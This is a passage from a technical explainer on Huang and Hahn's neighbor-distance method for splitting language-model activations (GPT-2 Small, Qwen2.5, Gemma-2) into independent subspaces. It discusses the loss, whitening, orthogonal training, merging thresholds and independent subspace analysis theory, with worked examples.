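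Huang and Hahn cite the entropy estimator of Kozachenko and Leonenko and the work of Kraskov and colleagues, but nothing on ICA or ISA. Their contribution is to apply the idea to language models, at a much larger scale. In an ISA experiment in *Estimation of Rényi Entropy and Mutual Information Based on Generalized Nearest-Neighbor Graphs*, Pál, Póczos and Szepesvári (2010) recovered six three-dimensional sources mixed in an 18-dimensional space, using 2,000 points. They first found the individual axes with an ordinary ICA algorithm, so they needed neighbor distances only to group them. GPT-2 Small has 768 dimensions, and NDM also learns the axes themselves from neighbor distances.

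### Sixteen points in four dimensions

A small example shows how the loss and total correlation relate. In a space with coordinates $x, y, z, w$, group A has four possible positions in the $xy$ plane, $(1,0)$, $(-1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(0,-1)$, and group B has the same four in the $zw$ plane. Taking every combination once gives 16 points.

Suppose we split the space into $xy$ and $zw$. In the $xy$ plane, the 16 points fall on four positions, with four points at each. Every point coincides with three others, so the mean neighbor distance is 0, and the same is true in $zw$. Each plane has four equally likely positions, so its entropy is 2 bits. The joint entropy of the 16 points is 4 bits, so the total correlation is $2 + 2 - 4 = 0$ bits.

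Now split the space into $xz$ and $yw$. Half the points have $x = 0$, because group A has used its $y$ axis, and half have $z = 0$ for the same reason. The points fall in the $xz$ plane as follows:

| Positions in the $xz$ plane | Number of positions | Points on each | Distance to nearest neighbor |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(\pm1, \pm1)$ | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| $(\pm1, 0)$ and $(0, \pm1)$ | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| $(0, 0)$ | 1 | 4 | 0 |

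Only the four corner points lack a coinciding neighbor, so the mean distance is $4/16 = 0.25$. The entropy is the sum of each position's probability times the bits needed to specify it:

$$4\cdot\tfrac{1}{16}\cdot 4 \;+\; 4\cdot\tfrac{1}{8}\cdot 3 \;+\; \tfrac{1}{4}\cdot 2 \;=\; 3 \text{ bits}.$$

The $yw$ plane gives the same numbers, so the total correlation is $3 + 3 - 4 = 2$ bits. NDM's loss is 0 for the first split and $0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5$ for the second, so both measures are lower when the groups are kept apart.

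PCA can't distinguish between these splits. Every coordinate has variance ½ and every pair of coordinates is uncorrelated, so the variance is the same in all directions. But $x$ and $y$ are dependent, since $y = 0$ whenever $x = 1$. PCA uses only variances and correlations, so it can't detect this kind of dependence.

The loss also changes gradually as the partition gets worse, so it can guide training. If we start from the correct split and turn the $x$ and $z$ axes by 10 degrees in their common plane, the mean neighbor distance rises from 0 to about 0.087 in each block. Total correlation computed by counting exact positions would be a much worse guide. The same small turn separates points that used to coincide, which raises the total correlation from 0 to 3 bits, more than for the completely wrong split.

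An incorrect split can also get a perfect score. Group A's four points are the corners of a square. Their coordinates along its sides, $(x+y)/\sqrt2$ and $(x-y)/\sqrt2$, are independent, and each takes two equally likely values. The same is true of group B. A block that pairs one of A's side coordinates with one of B's therefore also has a neighbor distance of 0, and the total correlation is again 0 bits. This tie depends on every feature having the same strength. If the strengths vary, both of A's side coordinates share the magnitude of whichever feature is active, so they become dependent and belong in the same block.

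### Where distance and entropy disagree

The step from the ISA cost to NDM's loss drops both the logarithm and the factor $D$. Huang and Hahn present the link to entropy as heuristic. The estimator in their appendix has the form

$$\hat H = \frac{1}{N}\sum_n \log \epsilon_n + \text{const.},$$

without the factor $D$ that appears in the formulas of Kraskov and colleagues, Singh and Póczos, and Pál and colleagues. Within a single subspace, omitting it makes no difference to which rotation is best. In a sum over subspaces of different sizes, it changes how much each one counts.

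With blocks of 32 and 128 dimensions, shrinking all distances by 1% lowers the estimated entropy of the larger block four times as much as that of the smaller one. The same shrinkage lowers NDM's loss in proportion to the distances themselves. If the two blocks have the same variance per dimension, distances in the larger one are only about twice as long, so NDM's loss gives the larger block roughly half the relative weight that the entropy estimate would.

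Huang and Hahn had a version of this problem when they replaced Euclidean distance with cosine distance, which compares only the directions of two vectors. In preliminary runs, training improved the small subspaces and neglected the large ones. They fixed this by weighting each subspace's loss by its dimension, but they don't use these weights with Euclidean distance. NDM starts with blocks of equal size, so the lack of weights matters only after it has merged some of them.

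Dropping the logarithm avoids a problem with repeated points. In the 16-point example, some points coincide under both splits. The distance between them is zero, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so the estimator can't distinguish the splits. Singh and Póczos rule out this case by assuming that the distribution never produces repeated points, but real activations sometimes repeat. For example, two texts that begin with the same token have identical activations at that position. Huang and Hahn also report that including the logarithm did not help in preliminary experiments, though they give no numbers.

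There is a theoretical defense too. Pál and colleagues worked with Rényi entropy, a family of measures with a parameter $\alpha$ that includes ordinary entropy as the case $\alpha = 1$. For distributions confined to a bounded region, they proved that the sum of the $p$-th powers of neighbor distances yields an estimate of the Rényi entropy with $\alpha = 1 - p/D$. Plain distances correspond to $p = 1$, and their formula then becomes

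$$\hat H_{1-1/D} = D \log(\text{mean neighbor distance}) + \text{const.}$$

For a 32-dimensional subspace, $\alpha$ is about 0.97, close to the 0.99 that Pál and colleagues used to approximate ordinary entropy in their ISA experiment. So for one subspace of that size, the mean distance is a reasonable substitute for entropy.

The more serious problem is that NDM combines the subspaces by adding their mean distances, whereas the formula adds $D$ times the logarithm of each mean distance. NDM can therefore favor the wrong partition when the groups differ in scale.

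To see how, suppose group A places points evenly in a square with sides of length 10, except that $x$ and $y$ always fall in the same half of their range. The points then cover two diagonally opposite quarters of the square, with a total area of 50. Group B does the same with $z$ and $w$ in a square with sides of length 1, covering an area of 0.5. In two dimensions, the mean neighbor distance among $N$ evenly scattered points is about $\sqrt{\text{area}}/(2\sqrt N)$. With 10,000 points, we get:

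| Split | Areas | Mean neighbor distances | NDM loss | Total correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $xy$ and $zw$ | 50 and 0.5 | 0.035 and 0.004 | 0.039 | 0 bits |
| $xz$ and $yw$ | 10 and 10 | 0.016 and 0.016 | 0.032 | 2 bits |

NDM's loss is lower for the wrong split. The sum is small when the blocks have similar distances, and mixing the two groups evens the distances out. Summing the logarithms of the distances would avoid this mistake, because $\log_2 50 + \log_2 0.5$ is exactly 2 bits less than $\log_2 10 + \log_2 10$. Without logarithms, the loss in this example favors the wrong split once A's square is about six times as wide as B's.

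Differences in scale are common in language models. Among the 32-dimensional subspaces that Huang and Hahn found after layer 9 of GPT-2 Small, the variance ranges from about 300 to 4,800, a fourfold difference in standard deviation. The example, though, has only mild dependence within each group, at one bit. When feature groups confine activations to a few lines, the distances in the correct blocks are far smaller, so it would take a much larger difference in scale to reverse the ranking. NDM should therefore be most reliable for mutually exclusive alternatives and less reliable for loosely related variables.

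Measurements on real models suggest that neighbor distance is a good enough substitute to be useful. Huang and Hahn used a separate method to estimate the mutual information between pairs of subspaces. The values were much lower after training than for blocks of the same sizes along the original axes. Minimizing neighbor distance therefore reduces dependence, but it may not find the most independent partition.

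### Whitening and what it assumes

ISA methods usually begin by whitening the data, which NDM does not do. Whitening subtracts the mean and rescales the space so that every direction has variance 1 and all coordinates are uncorrelated. If $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the activations, the whitened activation is

$$z = \Sigma^{-1/2}(h - \bar h).$$

Szabó and colleagues show why this helps. Suppose the whitened data are a mixture $z = As$ of independent sources $s$, where $A$ is an unknown invertible matrix. We can take the sources to be white as well, because rescaling the coordinates within each source doesn't affect whether the sources are independent. Then

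$$I = E[zz^\top] = A\,E[ss^\top]\,A^\top = AA^\top,$$

which means that $A$ is orthogonal. Whatever the original mixing was, only a rotation remains to be found.

Whitening would help in the earlier example, where two independent numbers, $a$ and $b$, were stored along directions 60 degrees apart and no rotation alone could separate them. If both have variance 1, the activations vary most along the direction halfway between the two. Whitening shrinks that direction by a factor of 0.82 and stretches the perpendicular one by 1.41. This widens the angle between the directions for $a$ and $b$ from 60 to 90 degrees, so a rotation can then give each number its own coordinate. Whitening would also bring groups to a similar scale, which would remove the main cause of the error in the example with the two squares.

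However, whitening relies on the variables being uncorrelated. If a model stores two variables with a correlation of 0.5 along perpendicular directions, a rotation of the raw activations can give each variable its own coordinate. After whitening, the directions are 120 degrees apart, and no rotation can separate the variables. Variables in real text are often correlated, as the overlapping directions for "December" and "Christmas" showed.

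Whitening also has practical drawbacks. It amplifies directions with very little variance, which may hold mostly noise, until they count as much as those with the most variance. Subspaces that are orthogonal after whitening are also generally not orthogonal in the original residual stream, so a layer that writes into one could change the orthogonal projection onto another.

NDM works on raw activations, so it needs the model to already store its variables at right angles. But it can tolerate some correlation between the variables, and its subspaces remain orthogonal parts of the residual stream. The tests on syntax and meaning gave mixed evidence on whether language models store variables at right angles. Huang and Hahn compared distance measures, text sources and training settings, but did not compare raw activations with whitened ones.

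## Training the rotation

Huang and Hahn train $R$ by gradient descent, the method used to train neural networks, because no formula gives the rotation with the smallest neighbor distances. Each step estimates how small changes to $R$ would affect the loss, then moves $R$ in a direction that lowers it. The procedure is more complicated than ordinary training because the loss requires a search for nearest neighbors and $R$ has to stay orthogonal throughout.

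### One training step

The first job is to run the language model on ordinary text and store its activations at one layer in a buffer. $R$ starts as the identity matrix, so the first subspaces are just blocks of the original coordinates, 32 at a time in GPT-2 Small. Each step then has four parts:

1. Take a batch of 128 activations out of the buffer and multiply them by the current $R$.
2. Rotate a large pool of other activations from the buffer in the same way, and find each batch member's nearest neighbor in each subspace.
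3. Recompute the distances to these neighbors, this time tracking how they depend on $R$.
4. Average the distances over the batch and the subspaces, and use the gradient of this average to update $R$.

The size of the pool is called the search number. Huang and Hahn used at most $25 \times 2^{14}$, or 409,600. GPT-2 Small starts with 24 blocks, so a single step compares about 1.3 billion distances. To save memory, the algorithm goes through the pool in chunks and keeps only the closest candidate so far. It also doesn't track gradients during the search, because that would mean storing intermediate results for every distance when only the smallest ones enter the loss.

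### What the gradient ignores

Step 3 treats the choice of neighbor as fixed. For one activation in one subspace, let $D_m(R)$ be the distance to candidate $m$, and let $n^*$ be the nearest candidate under the current $R$. As long as $n^*$ stays nearest, the smallest distance is simply $D_{n^*}(R)$, so fixing the neighbor gives the correct gradient. If an update to $R'$ brings another candidate closer, then

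$$\min_m D_m(R') \le D_{n^*}(R'),$$

so on the same batch and pool, a change of neighbor can only make the loss lower than expected.

The gradient doesn't account for candidates that would become nearest after a larger rotation. Suppose a subspace has a single axis in a plane, currently horizontal, and an activation has two candidates at offsets $(1, 0.5)$ and $(1.2, -2)$ from the activation. Along the axis, they are 1 and 1.2 away. The gradient depends only on the first candidate, which is nearer, so following it turns the axis clockwise. After 10 degrees, that candidate is 0.90 away. Turning the axis 10 degrees counterclockwise would have brought the second candidate to 0.83.

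### Keeping the matrix orthogonal

An ordinary gradient update changes each entry of $R$ separately, so the result is generally not orthogonal. Without the orthogonality constraint, training could shrink $R$ toward zero, which would move all the transformed activations toward the same point and reduce the loss toward zero without separating anything.

One solution is to restore orthogonality after each update, as Hyvärinen and Köster did in *FastISA* (2006), an earlier algorithm for independent subspace analysis. Huang and Hahn instead compute $R$ from other numbers in a way that always gives an orthogonal matrix. They point to the software library PyTorch for this, without specifying which of its methods they used. For square matrices, the default in PyTorch's *torch.nn.utils.parametrizations.orthogonal* is built on the matrix exponential:

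$$Q = \exp(A), \qquad A^\top = -A.$$

The matrix $\exp(A)$ is orthogonal because $\exp(A)^\top \exp(A) = \exp(-A)\exp(A) = I$. In two dimensions, $A$ has one free number, the angle of rotation. In 768 dimensions, it has 294,528, one for each pair of axes. The optimizer can change these numbers freely. *Cheap Orthogonal Constraints in Neural Networks* (Lezcano-Casado and Martínez-Rubio, 2019) explains that this turns the constrained problem into an unconstrained one, which standard training algorithms can handle. Saha and colleagues used a related formula, the Cayley map, for their supervised rotations.

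The exponential never produces a reflection, but it can still produce every partition, because flipping the sign of one axis turns a reflection into a rotation without changing any subspace.

### Recovering known groups

Huang and Hahn tested the procedure on four of their toy networks, which store independent groups of features in nearly orthogonal subspaces. These networks compute $h = Wx$ from known feature strengths $x$, so the rotated activation is $\hat h = RWx$. The matrix $RW$ has a row for each new coordinate and a column for each feature, and each entry shows how much that feature contributes to that coordinate.

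Suppose, for example, that one group has three features in a plane and another has two features along the remaining axis. A correct rotation might give

$$RW = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -0.5 & -0.5 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.87 & -0.87 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 & 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

If the first two rows form one subspace and the third row forms the other, each subspace depends on only one group. If the first and third rows formed a subspace instead, it would have nonzero entries in all five columns and would mix the groups. Work on independent subspace analysis uses the same check, with the mixing matrix in place of $W$. Pál and colleagues note that separation is perfect exactly when the product is a block permutation matrix, so that each recovered block depends on only one source.

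Training used only $h$, and the researchers looked at $RW$ to judge the result. They began with two-dimensional blocks, trained for 60,000 steps, and then merged blocks that remained strongly dependent while training continued. Huang and Hahn obtained these final partitions:

| Features in each group | Dimensions | Final block sizes | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20, 20 | 12 | 6, 6 | Correct |
| 5, 15, 5, 15 | 12 | 4, 4, 2, 2 | Correct |
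| 80, 80 | 32 | 18, 14 | Imperfect |
| 40, 80, 120, 160 | 64 | 18, 16, 16, 12, 2 | Imperfect |

In the second network, one block started with features from all four groups. After 3,000 steps it had features from two groups, and later from only one. In the third network, two groups of equal size got blocks of unequal size, and in the fourth, four groups ended up in five blocks. Huang and Hahn attribute these errors mainly to a few small blocks that the rotation never fully separated, rather than to the merging.

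They also checked whether the loss falls as the blocks become pure, meaning that each draws on one group. These are mean distances per block in the two smaller networks, measured with two search numbers:

| Network | Search number | After 3,000 steps | After 60,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20, 20 | 4 | 0.212 | 0.194 |
| 20, 20 | 1,024 | 0.011 | 0.004 |
| 5, 15, 5, 15 | 4 | 0.340 | 0.322 |
| 5, 15, 5, 15 | 1,024 | 0.016 | 0.004 |

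With a search number of 1,024, the loss fell by roughly two thirds in the first network and three quarters in the second. With a search number of 4, it fell by less than 10% in both. Yet Huang and Hahn trained with a search number of 4, which leaves only three candidates because their count includes the activation itself. They found that a small search number was crucial, but say they don't know why it helps.

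This may be because distant neighbors give better guidance early in training. With three candidates, the nearest one is usually far away, so the loss reflects the overall shape of the data and may change more smoothly as $R$ turns. With 1,023 candidates, the loss reflects fine detail that may matter only once a block is almost pure. This might also explain why larger search numbers generally gave better results in language models, because adding candidates brings the nearest neighbor much less close in high dimensions. If points fill a two-dimensional block evenly, going from 3 to 1,023 candidates makes the nearest neighbor about 18 times closer. In a 32-dimensional block, going from 3 to 409,599 candidates brings it only about 30% closer. The toy experiments don't test this explanation.

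### Rotations that get stuck

Huang and Hahn found that in the toy networks, $R$ usually got stuck with one block drawing on two groups. Such a block typically had a high loss, and neither more training nor different optimizer settings seemed to help.

The earlier example with 16 points in four dimensions shows how this can happen. To get from the wrong split, $xz$ and $yw$, to the correct one, $xy$ and $zw$, we can turn the $z$ axis of the first block toward $y$ while the $y$ axis of the second block turns toward $-z$. The loss changes as follows:

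| Rotation | 0° | 10° | 14° | 45° | 60° | 75° | 90° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0 |

The loss rises at first because the rotation separates points that coincided in the wrong split, and it falls below its starting value only after the rotation passes 60 degrees. Any small rotation that mixes the two blocks raises the loss, so the wrong split is a local minimum and gradient descent gets stuck there. The loss therefore guides training well only from some starting points, such as those near the correct split.

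To escape such minima, Huang and Hahn remixed two blocks at random every 3,000 steps during the first 60,000. They chose the block $a$ with the largest loss, and then picked a partner $s$ with probability

$$p(s) = \frac{I(a,s)\,L_s}{\sum_{s' \ne a} I(a,s')\,L_{s'}},$$

where $I(a,s)$ is the estimated mutual information between the blocks and $L_s$ is the loss of block $s$. This favors a partner that also has a high loss and shares information with $a$, as one would expect if the same groups were spread across both. To choose the blocks, they measured the losses with a search number of 1,024, because this identified mixed blocks more accurately than the search number of 4 that they used for training.

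They then multiplied the four rows of $R$ belonging to the two blocks by a random $4 \times 4$ orthogonal matrix. $R$ stays orthogonal, the other blocks don't change, and the two blocks together still span the same four dimensions. Only the way those dimensions are divided between the two blocks changes, so further training may now separate the groups without losing progress on the other blocks.

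Remixing lowered the loss and gave cleaner blocks, but it became less effective as the number of features and dimensions grew. It showed no benefit in preliminary runs on language models, so Huang and Hahn didn't use it there. Training on language models may still get stuck in local minima. In a variant that splits the space in two, blocks of 25 and 75 dimensions gave quite different results from blocks of 75 and 25, even though both orders allow the same partitions. The starting point must have affected where training ended up. $W$ is unknown for a language model, so one can't inspect $RW$ to find the mixed blocks.

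Local minima were already a problem in independent subspace analysis. Hyvärinen and Köster tested their algorithm on artificial data with ten independent four-dimensional subspaces. From random starting points, it always ended in a local minimum. Even when they started from the correct solution plus some noise, it reached the best solution in only 6 of 15 trials. They suspected that the model they were fitting caused the problem, rather than their algorithm, because earlier work had the same problem. Their method compares the lengths of the projections onto each subspace, while NDM compares neighbor distances, so these failure rates don't carry over to NDM.

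Learned-Miller and Fisher distinguished local minima that would exist even with unlimited data from false minima, which appear when a rotation happens to line up some of the sample points. They smoothed out the false minima by replacing each point with about 30 noisy copies, and searched exhaustively over angles instead of using gradient descent. NDM should be less affected by chance alignments because it draws a new batch at every step and because its loss has no logarithm, so a pair of coinciding points only adds a zero to the average. But new batches don't remove the minima that would exist even with unlimited data.

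Searching over angles is hard to scale up. *Least Dependent Component Analysis Based on Mutual Information* describes a method that rotates two coordinates at a time, estimates their mutual information at about 150 angles, fits a smooth curve to the estimates, and chooses the angle where the curve is lowest. In GPT-2 Small, one pass over all pairs of coordinates would require about 44 million estimates. Like ICA, the method finds single coordinates, so one would still have to group them into subspaces.

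### Settings and cost for language models

For GPT-2 Small, Huang and Hahn used the following settings:

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Text | MiniPile |
| Distance | Euclidean |
| Batch size | 128 activations |
| Optimizer | Adam, learning rate 0.0003 |
| Search number | 16,384, 81,920 or 409,600 |
| Maximum length | 100,000 steps |

The training runs for Qwen2.5-1.5B and Gemma-2-2B kept most of these settings, but used only the largest search number and allowed up to 150,000 steps. Training usually stops before that limit, once no pair of subspaces is dependent enough to merge.

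With the largest search number, one partition took the following time on a single H100, a data-center GPU:

| Model | Steps | Time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | about 80,000 | about 2 hours |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | about 80,000 | about 8 hours |
| Gemma-2-2B | about 50,000 | about 8 hours |

Rotating the pool at every step takes much of the arithmetic, and that work grows with the square of the number of dimensions. Qwen2.5-1.5B has twice as many dimensions as GPT-2 Small, and its run took four times as long for the same number of steps.

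These times are for the residual stream at one point in the model, and each further layer needs its own rotation. At two hours each, partitioning the stream after all 12 layers of GPT-2 Small would take about a day. Choosing the settings took more computation, because Huang and Hahn tried 24 combinations of search number, merging interval and merging threshold on four layers, which meant training 96 rotations. For a fixed amount of computation, a larger search number leaves time for fewer steps, and they don't know whether a larger search number or more steps is better.

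## Setting the number and size of the subspaces

Gradient descent can't choose the number of subspaces or their sizes, because these are whole numbers and can't be changed by small amounts. Huang and Hahn start with many small subspaces and merge those that remain dependent during training. For GPT-2 Small, this left 11 to 13 subspaces at each of the four layers they tested. Across all the settings they tried, the number ranged from 5 to 19. Theorems from independent subspace analysis (ISA) establish when the data alone determine the number and sizes, and they help explain why a method for real activations needs a threshold.

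### Merging dependent blocks

GPT-2 Small has 768 dimensions, and training begins with 24 blocks of 32. With the settings that Huang and Hahn eventually chose, the procedure runs as follows:

1. Train $R$ for more than 20,000 steps without merging anything.
2. Estimate the mutual information (MI) between every pair of blocks. With 24 blocks there are 276 pairs.
3. Divide each estimate by the total number of dimensions in the pair.
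4. Go through the pairs above a threshold of 0.04, highest first, and merge them. Skip any pair that includes a block already merged in this round, and merge at most $S/8$ pairs, where $S$ is the current number of blocks.
5. Train for another 8,000 steps and go back to step 2. Stop when no pair exceeds the threshold.

A merge doesn't change $R$, except that its rows may need reordering. It does change the loss, because training now computes nearest neighbors in the combined block and no longer optimizes the separation between the two halves.

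Independence alone can't determine when to stop merging. Merging blocks $A$ and $B$ lowers the total correlation by their mutual information, $I(A;B)$, which is never negative, so a single block that holds everything would get the best score. The threshold therefore requires each merge to remove a minimum amount of dependence per dimension. Two blocks can't share more information than they contain, so Huang and Hahn divide by dimension, which they use as a very rough estimate of how much information the blocks contain.

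Suppose that $A$, $B$ and $C$ have 32 dimensions each and $D$ has 64, with these invented estimates:

| Pair | Dimensions in total | MI | MI per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| $A$ and $B$ | 64 | 3.0 | 0.047 |
| $B$ and $C$ | 64 | 2.8 | 0.044 |
| $A$ and $D$ | 96 | 3.0 | 0.031 |

$A$ and $B$ merge. $A$ shares just as much information with $D$, but that pair has more dimensions and falls below the threshold. $B$ and $C$ are above the threshold, but $B$ has already merged in this round. In the next round, $A$ and $B$ form a 64-dimensional block, which must share $0.04 \times 96 = 3.84$ with $C$ for the two to merge. If the rotation hasn't changed much, they share at least 2.8, because adding $A$ to $B$ can't remove information about $C$, but they may share less than 3.84. $C$ could then stay separate only because $A$ merged with $B$ first.

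Dividing by the total dimension also makes it hard to merge a small block into a large one. If a 32-dimensional block shares 5 units of information with a 128-dimensional block, the ratio is again 0.031 and the two are not merged, even if those 5 units are nearly everything the small block encodes.

### How the estimator works

Huang and Hahn estimate MI with a method from Kraskov and colleagues that, like the entropy estimator described earlier, relies on distances between neighbors. For each activation, it finds the distance to the $k$-th nearest neighbor in the two blocks together, where the distance between two activations is the larger of their distances in $A$ and in $B$. It then counts how many activations are closer than this in $A$ alone, $n_A$, and in $B$ alone, $n_B$. The estimate from $N$ activations is

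$$\hat I(A;B) = \psi(k) + \psi(N) - \big\langle \psi(n_A + 1) + \psi(n_B + 1) \big\rangle,$$

where $\psi$ is the digamma function and the angle brackets denote an average over the activations. If the blocks are independent, many activations that are close in $A$ are far away in $B$, so the counts are large and the estimate is near zero. If the blocks are dependent, activations that are close in one tend to be close in the other. The counts are then small and the estimate is high. The result is in nats, which use natural logarithms, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.

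Before estimating mutual information, Huang and Hahn rescale each block to a total variance of 1. Rescaling doesn't affect the true mutual information, but without it, the block with the longer distances would largely determine which activations count as neighbors.

This estimator, like the entropy estimator, is less reliable in many dimensions. Some of the resulting bias should matter little when comparing pairs of equally sized blocks, since it affects them similarly. It matters more when the blocks differ in size.

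Leaving ties aside, the estimate also can't exceed $\psi(N) - \psi(k+1)$, because the counts can't be small enough. With 10,000 activations and $k = 3$, this limit is about 8 nats. At a threshold of 0.04, two blocks with more than about 200 dimensions in total could then never merge, however dependent they were. The size of the largest blocks may therefore partly reflect the number of activations used in the estimate.

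### The configurations for GPT-2 Small

At the chosen settings, the partitions have 11, 11, 12 and 13 subspaces after layers 4, 6, 8 and 9. Huang and Hahn give the sizes for three of these layers:

| Layer | Subspaces | Dimensions of each |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 11 | 128, 128, 96, 96, 64, 64, 64, 32, 32, 32, 32 |
| 6 | 11 | 192, 128, 64, 64, 64, 64, 64, 32, 32, 32, 32 |
| 9 | 13 | 128, 96, 96, 64, 64, 64, 64, 32, 32, 32, 32, 32, 32 |

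After layer 9, six of the original 24 blocks never merged with another, while the largest subspace combines four.

These numbers depend on the threshold. With the largest search number, and with merges every 4,000 or 8,000 steps, the counts for layers 4, 6, 8 and 9 were:

| Threshold | Merging every 4,000 steps | Merging every 8,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 5, 6, 5, 6 | 9, 9, 9, 9 |
| 0.03 | 7, 9, 8, 10 | 9, 9, 9, 10 |
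| 0.04 | 10, 10, 12, 13 | 11, 11, 12, 13 |
| 0.05 | 10, 13, 15, 16 | 12, 15, 14, 15 |

The repeated 9s are probably a side effect of the limit of 100,000 training steps, not a stable property of the network. With merges every 8,000 steps, starting at step 24,000, there is time for ten rounds. If $S/8$ is rounded down, the number of subspaces can fall no faster than 24, 21, 19, 17, 15, 14, 13, 12, 11, 10, 9, so it can be no lower than 9 after ten rounds. With merges every 4,000 steps, there is time for 23 rounds, and the same threshold left only 5 or 6 subspaces.

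If GPT-2 Small had a clear-cut number of independent parts, a range of thresholds should give the same number. In one of the toy networks, the two pairs of blocks that belonged together had ratios of 0.55 and 0.49, and every other pair was below 0.03, so any threshold between 0.03 and 0.49 would have selected the same two pairs. In GPT-2 Small, the counts in the 4,000-step column mostly keep rising with the threshold, which suggests that dependence between blocks varies continuously. The count of 13 after layer 9 therefore shouldn't be read as the number of variables the model has there.

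Comparisons between layers are more consistent. In all 12 settings with a threshold of 0.04 or 0.05, layer 9 ended with more subspaces than layer 4. This suggests that layer 9 divides more easily into weakly dependent parts, although the estimator's accuracy could also differ between layers.

Huang and Hahn picked the threshold by intervening on subspaces in GPT-2 Small and checking the effects against circuits that other researchers had already worked out. The rotation is unsupervised, but this choice relied on human knowledge of the model. The tests also didn't strongly favor one number of subspaces, since thresholds of 0.04 and 0.05 had the same score to two decimal places but produced 11 and 15 subspaces, respectively, in layer 6.

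The best threshold also varies by model. It was 0.02 for Qwen2.5-1.5B, which started from blocks of 64 dimensions, and 0.01 for Gemma-2-2B, which started from blocks of 72. Two starting blocks in Qwen therefore had to share $0.02 \times 128 = 2.56$ nats to merge, the same as in GPT-2 Small ($0.04 \times 64$). This may be a coincidence, but it could also mean that the estimated MI doesn't grow in proportion to dimension, although dividing by dimension assumes it does.

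### Why the sizes are multiples of 32

The subspace sizes for GPT-2 Small are all multiples of 32 because merging only joins whole blocks. A variable that needs 40 dimensions must either get a 64-dimensional subspace, which leaves room for other information, or have eight of its dimensions in another block. A variable that needs two dimensions has to share a block with other information. Huang and Hahn think models very likely have such small variables, for example sentiment, which takes only a few values.

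The starting size is usually half the width of an attention head. Huang and Hahn consider it a key setting, but they lacked the computing power to test it extensively. Smaller blocks would allow finer partitions but require more computation. Starting from 8 dimensions, for instance, would mean 96 blocks and 4,560 pairs to compare. Huang and Hahn also suggest merging until a target number of subspaces remains, though this would only replace choosing a threshold with choosing a number.

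### Splitting instead of merging

Huang and Hahn also tried the opposite approach, splitting the space repeatedly. For a space of 100 dimensions, they train a separate rotation for each of several splits, such as 25 and 75, 50 and 50, or 75 and 25. They keep the split with the lowest MI per dimension and then try to split each part again. If the first split was 75 and 25, the next might divide the 75 dimensions into 36 and 39, using a rotation that acts only within those 75. The process stops when no remaining split falls below the threshold, or after a set number of rounds.

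The result is a tree, which could be useful if the model's variables have parts. Huang and Hahn give the example of a subspace for the current token that divides into the token itself and the model's information about it. Splitting also allows more varied sizes. Four rounds on layer 9 of GPT-2 Small produced 12 subspaces ranging from 12 to 162 dimensions.

In these preliminary experiments, splitting took longer than merging and gave no better results. Splitting trains several rotations at each split and discards all but one. An early mistake is also permanent, because later rotations can't move a direction from one branch of the tree to another. With merging, $R$ can exchange directions between any two blocks until training ends.

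The two adversarial methods mentioned earlier, which reduced dependence less than this splitting method did, also divide the space in two, but someone has to fix the sizes in advance. The one that estimates MI uses a neural network $T$ that receives a vector $x$ from one subspace and a vector $z$ from the other:

$$I(X;Z) = \sup_T \; \mathbb{E}_{\text{matched}}[T(x,z)] - \log \mathbb{E}_{\text{shuffled}}\big[e^{T(x,z)}\big].$$

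In a matched pair, $x$ and $z$ come from the same activation, and in a shuffled pair they come from different ones. If the subspaces are dependent, the network can distinguish matched pairs from shuffled ones, and the estimate is high.

### When the data determine the sizes

ISA theory defines the right configuration without using a threshold. In *Towards a general independent subspace analysis*, Theis calls a group of variables irreducible if no invertible linear map can split off a smaller part that is independent of the rest. The goal is to divide the data into groups that are independent of each other, which rules out groups that are too small, and irreducible, which rules out groups that are too large. Nobody has to specify the sizes.

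Theis's theorem states that if the data have finite variances and no Gaussian part, this decomposition is unique, apart from the order of the groups and the choice of axes within each. The proof rests on showing that any irreducible independent part $X$ of the data must coincide with one of the groups already found. In the simplest case there are two groups, $S_1$ and a smaller one $S_2$, and

$$X = A_1 S_1 + A_2 S_2,$$

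where $X$ has as many dimensions as $S_1$. Theis uses the characteristic function, a transform of the probability distribution that factors into a product when variables are independent, to show that $A_2$ must be zero. So $X$ is just $S_1$ in different coordinates. If someone proposed a second decomposition, each of its groups would have to match a group in the first.

Theis only outlined this proof. Gutch and Theis later sketched a proof of uniqueness for groups of any size in *Independent subspace analysis is unique, given irreducibility* (2007).

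In the earlier example with 16 points, an incorrect split could tie with the correct one because both groups were reducible. The irreducible decomposition consists of four single coordinates, and pairing them in any way gives two independent planes.

Two independent Gaussian coordinates with equal variance form a round cloud that looks the same after any rotation, so no pair of axes fits the data better than another. Theis therefore puts all the Gaussian directions into one part, which the theorem identifies as a whole but doesn't divide further. If the variances differ and only rotations are allowed, the axes are unique, but any way of grouping them gives independent blocks. Parts of the residual stream might be close to Gaussian, because sums of many small independent contributions tend to be. Any division of such a part into blocks would be arbitrary.

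In practice, a threshold is still needed. Theis points out that estimation errors make exact separation impossible, so a strict algorithm would always return the whole space as one group. Theis's algorithm therefore ignores dependence below a cutoff. In a test with 10,000 samples of five sources, which had 1, 2, 2, 2 and 3 dimensions, it split one of the two-dimensional sources in two, and Theis found it quite sensitive to the cutoff. Real activations pose a harder problem, because their variables are probably dependent even with unlimited data. Applied strictly, the theory would then correctly return one 768-dimensional subspace, which leaves the residual stream unsplit.

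### Finding single components first

Many ISA algorithms avoid choosing block sizes at the start by finding one-dimensional components and grouping them afterwards. The total correlation between blocks can be written as

$$C(\text{blocks}) = C(\text{all coordinates}) - \sum_{s=1}^{S} C(\text{coordinates in block } s).$$

Ordinary ICA minimizes the first term. We can then fix the coordinates and group them so that as much of the remaining dependence as possible falls inside the blocks. This two-step method could in principle miss the best partition, because a rotation that makes the first term slightly worse might improve the second by more.

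The separation theorem gives conditions under which the shortcut works. Szabó, Póczos and Lőrincz, in *Separation Theorem for K-Independent Subspace Analysis with Sufficient Conditions*, proved it for whitened data in which the coordinates $u_i$ of each source satisfy

$$H\Big(\sum_i w_i u_i\Big) \ge \sum_i w_i^2\, H(u_i) \qquad \text{whenever } \sum_i w_i^2 = 1.$$

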